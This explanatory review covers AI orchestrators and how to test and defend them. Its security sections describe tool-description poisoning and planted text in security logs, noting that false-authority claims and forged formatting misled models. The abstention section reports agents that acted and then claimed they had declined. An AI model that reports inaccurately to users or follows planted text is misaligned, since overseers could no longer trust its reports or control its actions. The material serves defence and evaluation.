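An orchestrator chooses tools by their descriptions, which developers often load from outside servers. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can rewrite some of these descriptions but cannot change what any tool does. The orchestrator chooses each action based on its record so far and the full set of descriptions. The attack succeeds if the rewritten descriptions lead the orchestrator to plan a harmful action that it would not otherwise have planned.

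A tool's rewritten description can influence how the orchestrator uses the other tools even if the orchestrator never calls that tool, because every description stays in the model's input at every step.

Shi and colleagues tested this on 97 office, banking and travel tasks with 76 tools, and rewrote about 40% of the tool descriptions, mostly those of rarely used tools. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the attack succeeded on 10.3% of tasks, and on 19.6% when the rewritten descriptions belonged to important, often-used tools. GPT-4o was easier to mislead than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because it follows instructions better. Defences built for other kinds of planted instructions did not reliably stop the attack.

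Shi and colleagues propose a defence called Tool-Guard, which checks each planned tool call before running it. It uses a language model, prompted separately, to check whether the action fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. The prompts for these checks leave out the tool descriptions. If a planned call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list. From then on, the orchestrator plans once with each list, so the descriptions on one cannot affect its use of tools on the other.

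The separate lists keep the system useful. With the checks alone, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 59% to 27%, because the rewritten descriptions kept triggering calls that the checks then blocked. With the full defence, attacks succeeded on an average of 0.4% to 1.5% of tasks for three models, and on at most 2.1% when the attacker tuned the text against the defence. Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens and took 3.7 times as long. All the models tested are now old.

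Tool-Guard would probably miss the attack that matters most for a pool of classifiers. If a rewritten description leads the orchestrator to choose the worse of two chest X-ray classifiers, the call still fits the request and has correct arguments, so it passes both checks. *ToolFlood* (2026) reviews attacks of this kind, which tune a tool's description until models prefer it. Attackers usually tune the text on stand-in models, and it can work less well on a different target. *ToolFlood*'s own attack targets the search that builds the shortlist, so that suitable tools never reach the language model.

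Developers who own the whole pool of classifiers can avoid most of this danger by writing the descriptions themselves and freezing them. The danger is greatest when outside companies supply both the classifiers and their descriptions.

### Text hidden in the evidence

Security logs record web addresses, usernames and other text that the attacker wrote, so an orchestrator that reads logs also reads the attacker's words. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added misleading text to such fields and gave the logs to GPT-4o-mini. Direct orders to ignore previous instructions never made the model label a malicious log "benign", but false claims of authority and forged formatting worked much better. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 120 malicious logs.

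| Defence | False authority, when labelling logs | Forged formatting, when summarising logs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Marking the fields as untrusted data | 15% | 75% |
| Marking, plus a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Marking, plus a fixed set of permitted outputs | 33% | 38% |

Marking the fields helped most with labels, and adding a further restriction did not reliably help more. A fixed list of outputs cannot help if the false claim has already changed how the model weighs the evidence. Summaries were especially vulnerable because a model can leave out an attack without calling the log benign. An orchestrator that summarises its evidence before choosing a label might lose the decisive fact in the same way.

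GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and newer ones resist planted instructions better. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested two Google models on alerts from a simulated company network, which the models could close as harmless. Planted instructions changed the outcome of one case for Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and none for Gemini 4.

The models had more trouble with cover stories, which are plausible but false explanations for the suspicious activity. Another language model wrote text for the fields an attacker would control, learned only whether the alert had been closed, and tried again. Among attacks the models caught without planted text, flash-lite wrongly closed 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 17% on the first attempt and still 17% within four. Real attackers rarely learn an internal system's verdict so directly,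 so the first-attempt figures are more relevant to many systems.

A cover story is false evidence with no instruction to detect, and marking it as data does not make it less convincing. Only checking it against something the attacker did not write, such as the company's own record of who was on duty, can expose it. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in fact-checking systems, since an attacker can plant false documents where the system searches for evidence.

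#### Limiting what the model may decide

Another approach is to accept that planted text will sometimes work and limit the damage. In the system Canale recommends, ordinary code combines the detectors' signals into a risk score. Alerts with a score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, and the language model can close the rest only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

On three simulated networks, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the language model, Gemini 4, decided. The model cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and lost none of the other 25 attacks. An attacker planted cover stories for seven of those 25 attacks but hid none of them. The model closed the targeted alert twice, but each of those attacks had also raised another alert that the attacker could not reach. On three new networks, the model lost four attacks even without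 planted text.

### Which defence covers which threat

Each defence relies on something the attacker is assumed not to control. The table's entries are inferred from how the defences work, because none of these studies tested its defence against all three threats.

| Defence | Corrupted outputs | Altered input | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV with a fixed rule | Yes, if the independent check is accurate | No, because the check reads the same altered features | Yes, because the rule reads no text |
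| SARD | No, because it assumes the experts' costs are known | Yes, for small changes | No |
| RerouteGuard | No | Yes, for text added to queries | No, if the text is in tool descriptions |
| Tool-Guard | No, because it trusts earlier tool results | No | Yes, for descriptions that cause unrelated actions |
| Marking fields as untrusted | No | No | Partly, for planted instructions |
| A fixed limit on what the model may close | No, because the risk score comes from the detectors | No | Partly, because high-risk alerts bypass the model |

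The gap in the middle column is the hardest to close. Whoever sends a malicious file controls its bytes and any text inside it, and can use both at once to mislead the router, the detector and the language model. A nearest-neighbour check on the same file offers little protection against that. The system needs evidence from outside the file, such as a record of the network connections the file made when run on an isolated test machine.

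## How can an orchestrator's decisions be validated before anyone acts on them?

Developers can validate an orchestrator by freezing the whole system, running it on labelled cases it has never processed, and comparing it with simpler systems on the same cases. They can then run it on live cases without showing anyone its labels. Very few medical agents have reached this stage. Human review is also useful, but it cannot replace testing because reviewers often accept wrong machine labels.

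### Four systems, one set of cases

Validation should compare the full system with the best classifier alone, a fixed combination rule such as a weighted vote, and the orchestrator without its tools. The table shows invented results for 1,000 chest X-rays, 800 of adults and 200 of children.

| System | All | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full orchestrator | 90.0% | 93.0% | 78.0% |
| Best classifier alone | 88.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
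| Weighted vote | 89.8% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| Orchestrator without tools | 69.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% |

The orchestrator beats the best classifier by 1.5 points, but the vote does almost as well. Most of the gain therefore comes from using several classifiers, which ordinary code could do at lower cost. For children, the orchestrator did worse than the best classifier, which the overall figure doesn't show.

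Leaving out one of the four systems can hide the reason for a result. Wang and Vemuri could tell that their agent was copying its graph classifier because they had also run the classifier alone. The tests of the chest X-ray agent CSRL are among the few described here that included all four.

Developers should use cases outside the test set to choose the best classifier and set the weights of the vote. Picking whichever classifier did best on the test cases gives it an unfair advantage over the orchestrator.

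When two systems label the same cases, the evidence about which is better comes from the cases that only one of them gets right. Suppose the orchestrator alone is right on 40 X-rays and the classifier alone on 25, a net gain of 15 for the orchestrator. If the two were equally good, the net gain would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about √(40 + 25) = 8.1, and a gap of 15 or more in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If the counts were 20 and 5, the net gain would still be 15, but the standard deviation would be only 5, so a gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

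### How many cases are enough?

If a system's true error rate is e, the chance that it labels n independent cases without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a system makes no errors on 300 test cases, its true error rate is therefore at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. For other test sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

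Each error found makes the required test larger. To show that the error rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, developers need:

| Errors found | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A small test also fails many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. With 773 cases and three errors allowed, it would pass about 46% of the time. Developers have to fix the number of cases in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they add cases after each error until the result looks acceptable.

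The same arithmetic applies to each subgroup. If 30 of the 300 patients are children and the system makes no mistakes on them, its error rate for children could still be 9.5%. The uncertainty is greater for rare labels. If 1% of files are malicious, a random sample of 300 contains about three, and a detector that catches all three could still miss up to 63% of malicious files. A random sample would need about 30,000 files to include 300 malicious ones. It is easier to collect 300 malicious and 300 benign files separately, measure the error rate on each, and weight the two rates by how common each kind of file is in practice.

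These figures hold only if the cases are independent. Scans of the same patient tend to produce the same mistake, as do files from the same attack campaign. If 300 scans come from 100 patients, three from each, and errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the scans provide about as much information as 300/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 150 independent cases.

### When a correct warning counts as an error

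Software can easily score a label in a fixed field by comparing it with the true label. Written reports are harder to score, so researchers often use another language model, called a judge. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier finding because of how such a judge may have scored the reports.

In June 2026, Rodrigues reported an experiment in which three agents planned a trip together and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. Letting the agents read all of one another's messages raised the rate of false statements from 49% to 66%, apparently because the false information spread. But the judge may have counted any mention of a wrong value as a false statement. If so, it would have counted a planner's correction, such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", as an error.

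Rodrigues had not saved the outputs of those runs, so the revised paper re-scores a later version of the experiment, in which the rate had risen from 28.9% to 55.4%. Three judges from different companies decided whether each output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed it to another source, gave the right value or did not mention the fact. Sharing messages raised the rate by 20.0 points when every mention of a wrong value counted, but changed it by −2.1 points (95% interval −4.6 to +0.4) when only the agents' own assertions counted. None of the 50 outputs from the booking agent's two teammates asserted the wrong city as its own; 49 attributed it to another agent or source, and one gave the right city.

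Language models also produced the new labels, and no people have checked them yet. Some errors may still have spread, since teammates built on Llama asserted the wrong city in 2 of 40 outputs. The agents' prompts also included an instruction to flag discrepancies, so such reports were probably more common than they would be elsewhere.

This scoring fault would distort comparisons between orchestrators with and without tools, because a model without tools has no classifier errors to dispute. Suppose an orchestrator with tools asserts a false finding in 6% of its reports and correctly disputes a classifier's false finding in another 9%. A judge that counts mentions gives it an error rate of 15%. A model without tools that asserts a false finding in 10% of its reports has a measured error rate of 10%, so the worse system appears better. Developers can avoid this by scoring the final label separately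 from the text and having people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

### Does the orchestrator decline when it should?

A test can't show whether the orchestrator recognises the cases it should pass to a person unless it includes cases that the pool can't label correctly. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, made up of 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair contains a reason not to go ahead, such as a missing detail or contradictory records. An agent passes only if it carries out the sound task and declines the other or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

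The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at declining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

Two of the eight task types resemble problems an orchestrator of classifiers would face. Models did best when no available tool could do the job, passing 67% of pairs on average. They did worst when sources contradicted each other, which is similar to two classifiers disagreeing on a case. They passed an average of 28% of those pairs, and no model passed more than 40%. When a problem only became apparent during the run, 74% of the failures happened after a tool result had already revealed it.

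Failures to decline also took different forms:

| What the agent did when it should have declined | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Declined or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| Went ahead and reported a normal result | 19.7% |
| Took no harmful action but never said it was declining | 17.8% |
| Acted, then told the user it had declined | 2.6% |

The last group is small, but a reviewer who read only the final messages would count those runs as safe, so validation has to include the log of tool calls. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once, and all 17 models they tested now have successors. The tasks were chores such as booking travel and sending files, but the benchmark's design is a good one for developers to copy with their own classifiers. They could pair each ordinary case with a version in which, for example, the scan belongs to another patient.

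### Why every change calls for a new test

A test result applies only to the exact system tested, and a newer model may do worse. In the same benchmark, GPT-5 passed 49.6% of pairs and its successor GPT-5.1 passed 40.6%. On tasks that no available tool could do, the score fell from 72.8% to 40.5%. A developer who relied on GPT-5 to detect when no tool could do a task would have lost much of that protection by upgrading to GPT-5.1. The overall score recovered to 52.5% with GPT-5.5, but developers could have detected either change only by testing again.

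The choice of prompt also matters. When Rodrigues repeated part of the scoring with twelve combinations of Claude model and prompt, one showed a small but statistically clear increase in asserted errors. A new classifier changes the evidence the orchestrator receives and the cases on which the pool fails.

Developers also need to know which model version they tested. Rodrigues ran the agents through a service whose model names can point to different versions over time, so he or she could not record the exact version. Where a provider offers a fixed version, developers should use it and save every output.

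As a first check after a change, developers can run the old and new systems on the same recent cases, without needing the correct labels. The new system's error rate can exceed the old one's by at most the share of cases on which their labels differ. If none of 300 labels changes, the error rate has probably risen by no more than about one percentage point. If 12 change, experts can determine the correct labels for those 12 first. This check does not cover new kinds of input. Developers who repeatedly adjust the prompt to improve the score on one test set will also need fresh cases for the final test.

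### From old records to live patients

Old records are a convenient source of test cases, but they leave out much of what happens in use. A scan may arrive late or with the wrong details attached, and a hospital may replace its scanners. Fan and colleagues sort the evidence for medical agents into five levels:

1. fixed sets of questions or images
2. simulated environments built for agents
3. old patient records
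4. outside data or independent experts
5. live clinical work

Most of the studies in the review stopped short of the fifth level. The review also describes about 30 representative systems, none of which was tested mainly in routine care of real patients. The wider field has the same weakness. An earlier review, cited in this one, found that only 5% of 519 evaluations of language models in health care used data from real patient care, and 1.2% assessed calibration or uncertainty.

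Silent deployment is a safe way to begin testing at the fifth level. The orchestrator labels live cases, and researchers compare its labels with the diagnoses that doctors later confirm. The staff treating the patients never see the labels, so researchers can find problems that arise with real data before they harm anyone. Silent deployment can't show how doctors will respond to the labels. Testing that requires a further study in which some doctors see the labels and others do not.

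Fan and colleagues add that a system can reach the correct label through a faulty process, such as using an unsuitable imaging tool that happens to give the right answer. The more freely a system chooses its own steps, the more important it is to check those steps as well as the result. For an orchestrator, this means recording which classifiers it called, what they returned and whether it overruled them.

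### What human review catches

A reviewer is most useful when they have information that the system does not, such as a patient's earlier operation. If they see only the orchestrator's label and explanation, they have little basis for disagreeing.

Wrong suggestions can mislead even experts who have the full evidence in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers had deliberately chosen the incorrect suggestions, and the readers knew that their ratings would not affect any patient. Even so, the drop is large enough that developers should not assume a reviewer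 will catch most errors.

Good advice does not always help reviewers. Fan and colleagues cite one randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which it improved their decisions about managing patients. The only way to know how well reviewers and an orchestrator work together is to test them together.

#### How much there is to review

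Suppose a company scans 10,000 files a day, 1% of them malicious. Its orchestrator flags 99% of the malicious files and 1% of the benign ones, so analysts receive 99 real threats and 99 false alarms. If each file takes three minutes to review, they need almost ten hours a day. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, they would need almost 30 hours to review 594 files.

The analysts never see the one malicious file a day that the orchestrator clears. If they also checked 300 randomly chosen cleared files every day, they would find such a file about once a month. Random checks therefore find rare misses slowly, which is a strong reason to test the orchestrator beforehand on a large set of known malicious files.

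Developers can measure how carefully people review by planting cases with wrong labels. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 40%, and reviewing every label would reduce a 5% error rate to about 3%. The final error rate would be higher if they also overturned some correct labels. Reviewers will probably be less likely to copy the orchestrator's label if they give their own before seeing it, although this takes more of their time.

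### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on accuracy and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum percentage for accuracy. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

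None of these duties applies yet. An amending law of 8 July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, there are two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, which include employment, education and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains
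- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices

An orchestrator that reads X-rays would normally belong to the second group, and an ordinary malware scanner would usually fall outside both. The amending law also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where the safety law for a product gives equal protection, so the duties for medical systems could change.

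A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Developers preparing for Article 15 therefore have to choose their own test sizes and error limits for now.

### Grants and contracts labelled by a chatbot

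In April 2025, the US National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, the largest mass termination of grants in its history according to federal judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, had the grants checked for links to subjects such as diversity and "gender ideology", and used ChatGPT to label them. SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected* reports that the court described a sharp departure from the agency's normal review process and found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to cancel.

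McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional and exceeded the officials' legal powers. She also permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). The government therefore remained responsible for decisions it had based on a chatbot's labels. The case involved a single language model rather than a pool of classifiers.

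A similar case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows in more detail what a basic test could have caught. In 2025, a DOGE engineer wrote a program that used OpenAI models to label contracts "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them. Here too, the language models worked without classifiers. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them. Officials and the engineer say that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it, but staff told reporters that they could not see who made the final decisions.

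The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model recorded every detail of it as "not found" and still labelled it munchable. According to ProPublica, the prompt's only corrections for earlier mistakes dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged wrongly.
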